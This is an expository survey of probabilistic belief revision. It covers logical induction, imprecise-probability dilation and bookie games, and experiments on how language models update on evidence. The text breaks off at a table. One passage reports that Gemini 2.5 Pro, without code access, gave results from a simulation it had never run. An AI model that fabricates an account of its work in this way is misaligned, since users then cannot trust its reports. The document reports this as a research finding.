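Vovk (2023) studies disagreement between forecasters in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*. Two forecasters repeatedly publish probabilities for the whole future of a sequence, such as daily rain. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of play money against each forecaster and bets at the odds implied by their probabilities, but may never go into debt. Vovk proves that the sceptic can bet so that either their forecasts converge or his capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

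Suppose that, on a single toss, the first forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. The sceptic can buy a bet from the first forecaster for 1 unit that returns 0.625 on heads and 2.5 on tails, because its expected return by that forecaster's probabilities is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. He buys the opposite bet from the second. However the coin lands, one capital is multiplied by 2.5 and the other by 0.625, so their product grows by a factor of about 1.56. If the forecasters keep disagreeing this much, the product will exceed any limit, and so will at least one of the two capitals.

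This argument works only if the forecasters find out what happened. Vovk also considers Jeffrey's setting, where nobody may ever learn the outcomes for certain and the sceptic can profit only from changes in the forecasts. The sceptic then cannot profit from two forecasters who never change their forecasts, however much they disagree. To prove that forecasters converge in this setting, Vovk has to assume that their probabilities for any particular finite run of outcomes are already converging. So two radical probabilists who get no common feedback can disagree for ever without either being exploitable.

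### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea of limited risk to reasoning about mathematics. A classical bookie can guarantee a profit if he knows just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. If he has worked out that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and the reasoner sells him a ticket on it for 0.10, he is certain to make 0.90. A reasoner would have to know every logical truth to be safe from every such bookie.

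Their theory changes both who may bet and what counts as beating the reasoner. It has four parts:

- Each day the *reasoner* posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true.
- A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems as it proves them.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the posted prices. The time it takes on day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.
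- A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor but rises above every ceiling. On each day, one works out this value for every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no such trader exploits the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50, and from then on its profit grows by 0.50 a day without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion. If the reasoner had corrected the price soon after the theorem appeared, this trader would not have exploited it. Likewise, a bettor who knows one digit of π can make only a limited profit from that knowledge if the reasoner eventually corrects its price.

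Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in one sentence at 0.20 and 10 in another at 0.30, spending 5 in total. The deductive process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, without proving either. The shares are now worth at least 10, so the trader has gained at least 5.

The size of each trade must vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, there might be no stable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 0.50". At a price below 0.50 the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and at 0.50 or more it would be false and they would sell. If a trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm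 combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices from which this trader cannot profit.

### What the criterion guarantees

A reasoner that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*. Its price for each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, its prices obey the axioms of probability. It also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a program can quickly list statements that are all theorems, the inductor learns to give each new one a high probability, even if the shortest proofs are far too long for it to find in time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them. If an inductor has no efficient way of predicting remote digits of π, it learns to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7.

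An inductor is calibrated in the sense that if the proportion of truths among the statements it gives about 80% settles down in the long run, it settles at 80%. But the proportion may never settle. For example, statements might come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with an unpredictable digit deciding whether a whole batch is true or false. A probability of 50% is right for every statement, but at the end of a huge batch of truths, most of the statements that got 50% will have been true.

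A logical inductor also satisfies the martingale condition, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. But it should not satisfy Reflection in full. One counterexample is the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 0.80". If the reasoner learned in advance that the price would be 0.79, it should be certain that the sentence was true, whereas Reflection would require a credence of 0.79. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore adopt a slightly weaker condition. They also show that the price of such a sentence on day n approaches 0.80 as n grows, so that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it will fall on.

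The criterion guarantees nothing by a given date, because changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a reasoner meets it. A logical inductor could therefore post absurd prices for its first million days, and no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. A bookie with enough computing power to go beyond polynomial time may still beat a logical inductor. The algorithm is also very slow and has no way of deciding which questions are worth its time, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Still, they proved that an agent can change its mind by calculation, in ways it could not foresee, and be safe in the long run from every efficient bettor whose losses are limited.

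### Teaching a system with virtual evidence

Jeffrey's view leaves open where updates should come from. Demski points out that conditionalization has a similar gap, because it takes observations as given. The designers of an artificial agent choose its sensors, and *Radical Probabilism* suggests they can equally well choose other kinds of feedback for it to learn from.

Demski's fictional Jeffrey further proposes that a teacher could give a system virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract ones about how to think. For example, the teacher might send a likelihood ratio of 3:1 against the claim that a certain style of argument is reliable. A system with 60% credence in that claim, or odds of 3:2, would move to odds of 1:2, or about 33%. It is hard to teach this to a system that learns only by predicting a stream of data, because the reliability of a style of argument is never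 itself an item in the stream.

His opponent, who defends conditionalization, objects that some part of the system must still receive the teacher's signal and turn it into a ratio, and that this part is a fixed boundary between the system and the world. On this view, the system might as well treat "the teacher sent 3:1" as an observation, be certain of it, and conditionalize in the ordinary way. The fictional Jeffrey admits that the boundary exists but denies that the system needs a special class of propositions to represent what crosses it.

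The choice affects what happens when the teacher is wrong. A system that conditionalizes on having received the message can account for the teacher's reliability, and might treat the 3:1 as 3:2 or judge that the message may be forged. This requires credences about how often the teacher would send such a message if the claim were true and if it were false, and on abstract questions the system may have no track record to base them on. A system that multiplies its odds by the ratio does not need those credences, but it will update on a mistaken or forged lesson just as it would on a sound one.

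## What changes if the adversary chooses after the agent's observation?

To condition on a message, an agent needs to know how likely the message was under each possibility, and often it doesn't. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who knows how common flu and tuberculosis are and then learns a patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts, or by how much. A strict Bayesian would still assign probabilities to how addresses and diseases are related. The alternative is to represent the doctor's uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, one for each way they might be related.

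An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected loss to minimise. It can use the *minimax rule* instead. The agent finds each option's worst case, which is its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and picks the option whose worst case is lowest.

### An observation that does harm

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a small example in which X and Y can each be 0 or 1. The agent sees X, then guesses Y, and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. It knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Its set of probabilities contains every joint distribution of X and Y that agrees with this, including the three in the table.

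| | X is a fair coin, unrelated to Y | X always equals Y | X is always the opposite of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, given X = 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, given X = 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss from always guessing 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected loss from copying X | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected loss from guessing at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

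Before it sees X, the agent should plan to guess 1 whatever X turns out to be. Its expected loss is then 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan has a lower worst-case expected loss, because no plan can get below 1/3 if X is independent of Y.

Now suppose the agent sees X = 0 and conditions every distribution in the set on it. The resulting probabilities that Y = 1 range from 0 to 1. If the agent guesses 1 with probability q, it expects to lose q if Y is certain to be 0, and 1 − q if Y is certain to be 1. The larger of these is smallest when q is 1/2, so the agent guesses at random and expects to lose 1/2. The same happens if X = 1.

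The observation therefore raises the agent's expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2, and the agent could have predicted this. The increase is larger when the agent starts out knowing more. If Y = 1 had probability 0.99, the expected loss would be 0.01 if the agent ignored X, but still 0.5 if it conditioned on X. Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that such an agent would pay not to be told X. In this example, it would pay up to 1/6. An agent with a single distribution would never do this, because it never expects free evidence to make its decisions worse.

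Statisticians call the widening of the set *dilation*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives the example of a trial that randomly assigns treatment I to one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, and treatment II to the other. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. Once you learn that Tang got treatment I, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because you don't know which treatment is better.

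Instead of conditioning every member of the set, the agent could use Dempster's rule, which Gong and Meng also study. The rule divides the highest probability that any member gives to "Y = 1 and X = 0" by the highest that any member gives to X = 0. In the guessing example this is 2/3 divided by 1. The same calculation for Y = 0 gives 1/3, so the agent's credence that Y = 1 stays at 2/3 and there is no dilation. But Dempster's rule doesn't work well in every problem. In the Monty Hall problem, if you know nothing about how the host chooses, it gives each of the two closed doors a probability of 1/2, the naive answer.

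### Two games with a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the harm by imagining that a bookie picks the true distribution from the agent's set and wins whatever the agent loses. What the agent should do depends on when he picks. In the *early game*:

1. The bookie picks a distribution from the set.
2. Nature draws X from that distribution, and both players see it.
3. The agent guesses Y.
4. Nature draws Y from the same distribution, given X.
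5. The agent pays the bookie 1 if the guess was wrong.

In the *late game*, nature produces a value of X by any procedure, and both players see it. The bookie then picks a distribution, which must give that value of X a positive probability. The agent guesses, and nature draws Y from the bookie's distribution conditional on X.

The agent knows only one fact about the distribution, which is that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. The late bookie can satisfy this constraint and still make Y come out as 0 every time, because he picks the distribution after X is observed. If X is 0, he picks the distribution in which X always equals Y. If X is 1, he picks the one in which X is always the opposite of Y. Both distributions give Y = 1 a probability of 2/3, but an agent that always guesses 1 always loses. An agent that guesses by flipping a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the bookie does.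 The early bookie has to commit to one distribution before X is observed, so an agent that always guesses 1 loses only 1/3 on average.

The equal-knowledge standard for sure-loss arguments applies in the same way to both bookies, because each sees the same X as the agent and knows which distribution he himself picked. The late bookie's only advantage is that he can use X when he picks.

In the early game, X can also be evidence about which distribution the bookie chose. Suppose the set has only two members. Under the first, X is 0 nine times in ten, and when it is, Y is 1 nine times in ten. Under the second, both figures are one in ten. Seeing X = 0 in the early game suggests that the bookie picked the first distribution, so Y is probably 1. In the late game, X = 0 is not evidence about his choice, because he hadn't yet made it when X was observed.

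### Does the agent contradict itself?

Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent that plans to guess 1 and then guesses at random has switched games, though it seems inconsistent, much like an agent that plans one update and makes another. Both before and after the agent sees X, the right strategy is to always guess 1 in the early game and to guess at random in the late game. They prove that each strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium of its game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, independently used games of this kind to resolve a similar inconsistency.

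In the early game, the bookie can pick only one distribution, and the plan of always guessing 1 has its worst case after X = 0 under a different distribution from its worst case after X = 1. If X always equals Y, for example, the guess is sure to be wrong after X = 0 but sure to be right after X = 1. An agent that sees X = 0 can still be tempted to change its guess if it considers only the worst case for that observation.

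Under this answer, the agent has to care about what would have happened if X had been 1, even though it knows that X is 0. That makes sense against a real bookie, whose best strategy is to make X useless as a clue. It is less compelling when there is no bookie and the agent just doesn't know the distribution, which Grünwald and Halpern say is the usual situation. The agent then has to decide whether to judge its whole plan or only the part that remains after it observes X.

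Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, build the first option into the update. When an observation rules out some possible histories, their agent adds the value it would have obtained in them to its assessment of each distribution, then looks for the worst case. Their agents maximise reward, but the method works the same way for losses. In the guessing example, suppose X is 0 and the agent would have guessed 1 if X had been 1. Guessing 1 now gives a total expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution. Guessing at random would give a total of 2/3 if X were always the opposite of Y, so the agent keeps to its plan and guesses 1. With a single distribution, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning. In a test problem where the agents had no basis for a prior, Aryal and colleagues found that theirs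 had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) than standard learning agents.

The conflict never arises for *rectangular* sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities for X from one member, those for Y given X = 0 from another, and those for Y given X = 1 from a third. With such a set, the late bookie gains nothing by waiting, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that any choice that is minimax-optimal after conditioning was also optimal as a plan. The set in the guessing example is not rectangular, because recombining its members can give a distribution outside the set, in which Y is always 0.

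The agent could make its set rectangular, but only by misrepresenting what it knows. If it adds all the recombinations, it gives up the fact that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. If it keeps only the distributions in which X and Y are unrelated, it claims to know that X is irrelevant to Y. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* shows more generally that consistency between plans and later choices requires a rectangular set, so an agent may have to adopt distributions that its information excludes.

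Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, attributes the conflict to an incorrect list of what the agent expects to learn. An investor knows that a new drug has a 1/3 chance of regular results, but not how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad. She prefers a bet on "regular" to a bet on "good", and a bet on "good or bad" to a bet on "regular or bad", because she knows the odds of the bets she prefers. If she then learns that the results are not bad, both choices become the same choice between "regular" and "good", so she cannot keep both preferences.

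Hill objects that this assumes she expected to hear exactly whether the results were bad. She may have thought the company would publish everything, or nothing. In that case, her original choice covered several situations and need not match what she would choose in any one of them. On this account, she would refuse information only if getting it meant losing other information she expected.

Hill's diagnosis suits an investor who is unsure what she will be told, but it is less helpful for an agent that knows it will see X and nothing else. Hill proves that such an agent must have a rectangular set if it is consistent. But the agent in the guessing example has a set that is not rectangular, and that set just reflects what the agent knows, so the two games explain its position better than Hill's diagnosis does.

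### When should an agent ignore what it sees?

In the early game, the agent can safely ignore X if, for every distribution of Y that its set allows, the set also contains a joint distribution with the same probabilities for Y and with X independent of Y. The bookie can then make X uninformative about Y, so no plan that uses X has a better worst case than the best plan that ignores it. The doctor who knows nothing about how disease varies across the city meets this condition, and can reasonably choose a treatment without considering the address.

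Sometimes neither ignoring the evidence nor conditioning on it is best. Take the Monty Hall problem with a host whose habits you don't know. You lose 1 if you end up with a goat, and 1.1 if you switched to get it. There are three policies to compare:

- If you ignore which door he opens, all three doors look equally likely, so you avoid the penalty by keeping your own. You lose 2/3 on average.
- If you condition every distribution in the set, the probability that the car is behind your door could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The minimax choice is then to switch with probability 1/2.1, or about 48%, and you lose about 0.52 on average.
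- If you always switch, you lose 1.1 × 1/3, or about 0.37.

Always switching is the minimax plan in the early game, but you can't derive it by conditioning the set on anything and then applying the minimax rule.

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single new distribution that is safe however the speaker chooses what to say. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. Coarsening at random cannot hold here, because the two sets overlap. If you hear {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive conditioning gives each number 1/4. The worst-case answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

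These figures are right if the speaker chooses at random when the roll is 3 or 4, and your score doesn't depend on whether he does. Van Ommen and colleagues score a forecast by its *logarithmic loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true result. The speaker has a choice only when the roll is 3 or 4, and your forecast gives each of those numbers 1/6 whichever set he names. Your expected loss is about 1.33, compared with 1.39 for naive conditioning. In other problems, the best forecast can depend on the scoring rule.

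### Calibration

Grünwald and Halpern also judge update rules by calibration, which they extend from single probabilities to sets of probabilities. They group the observations after which an agent would give the same range of probabilities for Y. The agent is calibrated if that range matches the probabilities Y could have, given that one of those observations occurred.

In the guessing example, whether X is 0 or 1, an agent that conditions on it reports that Y = 1 could have any probability from 0 to 1. Over all occasions, the probability that Y = 1 is exactly 2/3, so conditioning is not calibrated here, but ignoring X is.

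A calibrated rule can ignore useful evidence. If an agent knew that X always equals Y, but not how often either is 1, it could ignore X and still be calibrated, even though it could learn Y by observing X. Grünwald and Halpern therefore look for *sharply* calibrated rules, meaning calibrated rules for which no other calibrated rule is narrower. They prove that if the set contains every mixture of its members, a sharply calibrated agent always sorts the possible observations into groups and conditions on the group that contains its actual observation. Putting all observations in one group means ignoring X, and giving each observation its own group is ordinary conditioning. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is sharply calibrated.

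Calibration and the minimax rule can therefore recommend different things, as they do in the Monty Hall problem with a penalty.

### Is the minimax rule too pessimistic?

Few people face an opponent who picks the worst distribution for them, but Grünwald and Halpern reply that the minimax rule is often less pessimistic than it sounds. It tends to agree with what a Bayesian would do with a suitably spread-out prior, and in the ordinary Monty Hall problem it gives the usual advice to switch. This is a good defence of minimax plans made before the observation. It does not justify conditioning the set and then guessing at random, which *When Ignorance is Bliss* recommends against. Unless a bookie can respond to X, an agent that does this gives up 1/6 per guess for protection it doesn't need.

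Ignoring evidence can also increase an agent's losses. In another of their examples, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a wrong guess of 1 loses 1.4, and a wrong guess of 0 loses 1. The agent has seen four earlier pairs of X and Y. If it ignores X, it always guesses 0 and loses 0.5 on average. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior uses the four pairs to estimate how X and Y are related. If they are unrelated, the Bayesian sometimes infers a relationship anyway and loses about 0.07 more. But if X always equals Y, the Bayesian loses nothing, while an agent that ignores X still loses 0.5. An agent that wants to limit its regret therefore has reason to prefer the Bayesian method here.

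Peter Walley prefers one plan to another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set, rather than comparing their worst cases. He showed that conditioning is the only correct update by this standard. But the standard often leaves plans unranked. For example, once the agent has seen X, guessing 1 is better than guessing at random under some distributions and worse under others, so neither is preferable.

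The case for ignoring X also weakens as the agent learns more about how X and Y are related. If it knows that X matches Y at least 90% of the time, whichever value Y has, then copying X gives an average loss of at most 0.1, while the loss from ignoring X is still 1/3. If the agent knows the whole joint distribution, its set contains only that distribution, the early and late games are the same, and it should condition on X.

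Finally, the stakes must not depend on X. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent that guesses Y wrong loses 2 if X and Y differ but 1 if they match. An agent that always guesses 0 could lose 1 on average, because X might be 0 whenever Y is 1. It does better by guessing the opposite of X with probability 2/3 and copying X otherwise, which loses 2/3 on average however X and Y are related. So if the bookie can make the stakes depend on X, the agent may need to use X even when the bookie has to commit to a distribution before anyone sees it.

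## How do language models revise beliefs on uncertain evidence?

A language model has no betting prices of its own, so experimenters derive them from its output, either by asking for a number or by reading off the probability it gives to a word such as "yes". *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, calls these elicited credences the model's beliefs, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. The method is to elicit a prior, add evidence to the prompt, elicit a posterior, and compare it with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

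Most experiments follow this pattern, and the evidence is usually a plain statement that the model is meant to take as true, so they test ordinary conditionalization. Only a few give the model evidence that is hedged, partial or repeated.

### Do larger models update better?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took three measurements from separate runs of the same model. In one of their examples, a speaker is talking about literature:

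1. For the prior, they compared the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is".
2. For the likelihoods, they named each author as the favourite, then measured the probability that the speaker would go on to mention a taste for social observers.
3. For the posterior, they put the taste for social observers into the text and measured the probabilities of the two authors again.

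By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log odds between two authors should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between these two quantities over 6,460 cases. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion. Across all models in five families, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

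A model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1, so a high coefficient does not show that updates are the right size. All the models moved too little. For the largest Qwen model the slope was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 8 typically multiplied them by about 2.7. The shortfall was greater when the model assigned a lower probability to the wording of the evidence, so it may be partly due to the phrases used in the test.

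These models are small and old by today's standards, and none had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in conversations of several turns. It similarly found that larger models accumulated evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior.

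### Betting against a model

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books against three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three requirements:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.
- A more demanding version of an event cannot be more probable than a less demanding one.
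- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When models answered each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke almost every requirement in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini gave a 35% probability to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% to it doing neither. At those prices, a pair of tickets that each pay 1 if correct would cost 1.23 and return 1. Gemini also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass by the end of October, but 80% to it controlling at least 75%. A bookie could buy the first ticket from Gemini for 0.60, sell it the second for 0.80, and make at least 0.20.

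When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell sharply, to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of the 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues used a strict test that counted any deviation, however small. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might have given two different figures even to the same question. Some pairs are not quite equivalent either. For example, a court can "block" a rule for a few months without ever "striking it down". But randomness and loose wording can hardly explain 35% and 88%.

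A bookie who trades with two conversations is like the one who traded with Christensen's husband and wife, whose joint losses showed only that they disagreed. Disagreement is harder to justify in the model's case, since both conversations run the same network on the same information. Filbry and colleagues conclude that there is no lasting representation for both answers to draw on. The good results within one conversation fit this explanation, because a model with its earlier answer of 0.35 in context can produce a consistent second answer by subtraction.

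Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model in a side branch of the conversation what it had picked. GPT-4o changed its choice on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and almost every game with any model contained at least one change. The choices stayed stable only if the text of the conversation included them. The study also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, and all of its models are much less capable than today's best models.

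### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating directly, using two tasks in which a model chooses experiments and revises its beliefs after each result.

In *20 Questions*, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it judges how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. The experimenters also ask it how likely a "yes" would be for each animal and question separately, and calculate the correct posterior from those estimates. A model that wrongly thinks otters lay eggs can still do well if its later judgements are consistent with that belief.

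*ProteinWorld* has a right answer external to the model. The program generates eight kinds of protein with made-up names and attributes, and the prompt gives the model the prior and every probability distribution it needs. The model can choose among six experiments. Each task had 40 runs.

When they had to answer at once, without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study strayed far from the correct posterior after a few results. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments did. In 20 Questions, the weaker models' final probability for the true answer was close to zero.

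The better models often ranked the possibilities correctly but assigned them the wrong probabilities. In one simple ProteinWorld case, a single measurement should have led to probabilities of 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. When it could reason first, it worked through the formula for each protein and got the exact answer. With reasoning, the newer models were nearly exact throughout the simple version of the task, and Gemma's updates in 20 Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of words.

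A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posterior in one case.

| | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 26.6% |

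When Gemini could not run code, it identified simulation as the right method but reported results from a simulation it had not run. When the experimenters told it not to simulate, it relied on rough averages and gave Luminase and Somatoplexin credences of exactly zero. A zero credence is worse than an ordinary error because conditionalization can never raise it. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right figures.

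Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old models, and the newer ones tested are fairly small. Today's best models may therefore not fail in the same ways without reasoning, but there is no reason to think they would fail where these models succeeded.

### Is a consistent model a better one?

An update can follow from a model's other answers and still be wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compare several ways for a model to take in evidence. They define an *information processing gap* to measure how far an update departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

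Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model assigns a cough the same probability in two diseases, when it is much more common in one. Under exact updating with those probabilities, the cough would not change the relative odds of the two diseases. If someone asks the model directly for a diagnosis, it may still link the cough to the disease where it is more common, because its training data included many case reports. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the probabilities used in the calculation are accurate.

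The martingale condition requires present credence to equal the expectation of future credence, and it provides another test of consistency that doesn't need stated likelihoods. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. Its own answers add no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should not drift on average.

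For example, suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. If its probability for A would rise to 70% after writing A and fall to 45% after writing B, its expected next probability for A is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, which equals its current probability, as the condition requires. If the two probabilities would instead be 80% and 50%, the expected value is 68%, so the current 60% is too low to be consistent with the model's own updates.

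Llama's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty for drift did the same, without reducing accuracy. Earlier work had found violations in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, but Kim and colleagues argue that for ordinary questions the violation is mostly temporary.

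Settling down is necessary for the martingale condition but not sufficient, as they point out. Even satisfying the condition fully would be weak evidence of good updating. Suppose a program writes a list of answers, always giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the list so far. After three As and two Bs, it gives A a probability of 3/5. This program satisfies the condition perfectly without learning anything about the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that something like this feedback from earlier answers may steady the model.

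An agent that satisfies the condition should not be able to predict which way real evidence will next move its beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this idea to models that choose laboratory experiments. A second model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. Prior information had helped the models surprisingly little, which might have been because they kept relying on it for too long or because they dropped it too quickly. The updates ruled out the first explanation, since the models seemed to drop most of the prior information at the first batch of data. Later updates were better calibrated. The result depends on how accurately the second model estimated those probabilities.

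### From observation to belief to action

A model's stated probability may be a poor guide to the information it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game with hidden information: repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and a party game in which one player does not know the secret word. They asked each model about the hidden facts. They also trained *linear probes*, which are simple statistical predictors, to predict the same facts from the model's internal activity.

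The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on four of the five hidden facts. The updates measured by the probes also started with a much higher Bayesian Coherence Coefficient than the stated ones, but the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the two-choice games, Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's internal activity than those in the middle.

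Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the two-choice games if they had chosen the best reply to the belief the probe detected. Llama's own play covered 34% of the distance from random to perfect play.

This shows that the models wasted useful information, but not necessarily that they failed to act on a belief. The experimenters trained the probes on the true answers, so a probe can find information whether or not the model uses it. In the two-choice games, this information was mostly how often the opponent had made each move, and a predictor that saw only the game's history did nearly as well as the probe. Changing the network's activity along the probe's direction shifted play the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the information does affect the model's choices, but only weakly.

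### How much evidence stands behind an answer?

Two agents can have the same credence and respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), so an agent that has seen one head in two tosses and an agent that has seen 20 in 40 both estimate 50%. After one more head, the first agent's estimate rises to 60% and the second's to only 51.2%.

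In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a belief's current prediction its *content* and the number of observations the belief is worth its *weight*. To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence about a coin, added 16 new tosses, and compared how much the old and new evidence influenced its answer. If the old evidence still counted four times as much as the 16 tosses, its weight was 64.

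In one test, nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters received the same evidence in two forms, a list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence giving the number of heads and tails. Each form should count as 64 tosses. The list counted as between 20 and 53, depending on the model, and the sentence as between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the text, both forms counted as between 58 and 67 tosses.

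The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt stated a probability of heads instead of giving any tosses, no new evidence changed the answer to one version of the question, but with an equivalent version the same statement had a weight of 54. In another condition, the experimenters set the prediction by changing the network's activity directly, which is about as close as one can get to giving a model a new credence without evidence. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased this change, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place.

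Li and colleagues conclude that models retain an answer but not the evidence for it, and work out its weight each time by rereading the text. This fits the experiments in which consistency depended on what was in the conversation. It also creates a problem for systems that replace a long record with a summary to save space, because the summary can preserve the answer but change how easily new evidence overturns it.

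The position of evidence can also affect its influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports tests in which the same description of a study appears either first or later in a fixed set of four. In one group of models, the most accurate forecaster was the most sensitive to position. The effect was about one deciban, or multiplying the odds by 1.26. That model was also the worst at giving two pieces of evidence the combined weight implied by their separate effects.

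### Reports that share a source

Multiplying Bayes factors counts evidence twice if the reports are not independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much models double-count evidence. In their test, two sources each send three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. *Dependence* is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At 0 the reports are independent, and at 1 they are copies. The prompt includes all this information, so the right answer can be calculated exactly.

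If all three reports from a source agree, they should count as three independent reports when the dependence between them is 0, and as one report when it is 1. Between 0 and 1, the second and third reports add evidence, but less than the first.

| Dependence between a source's reports | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
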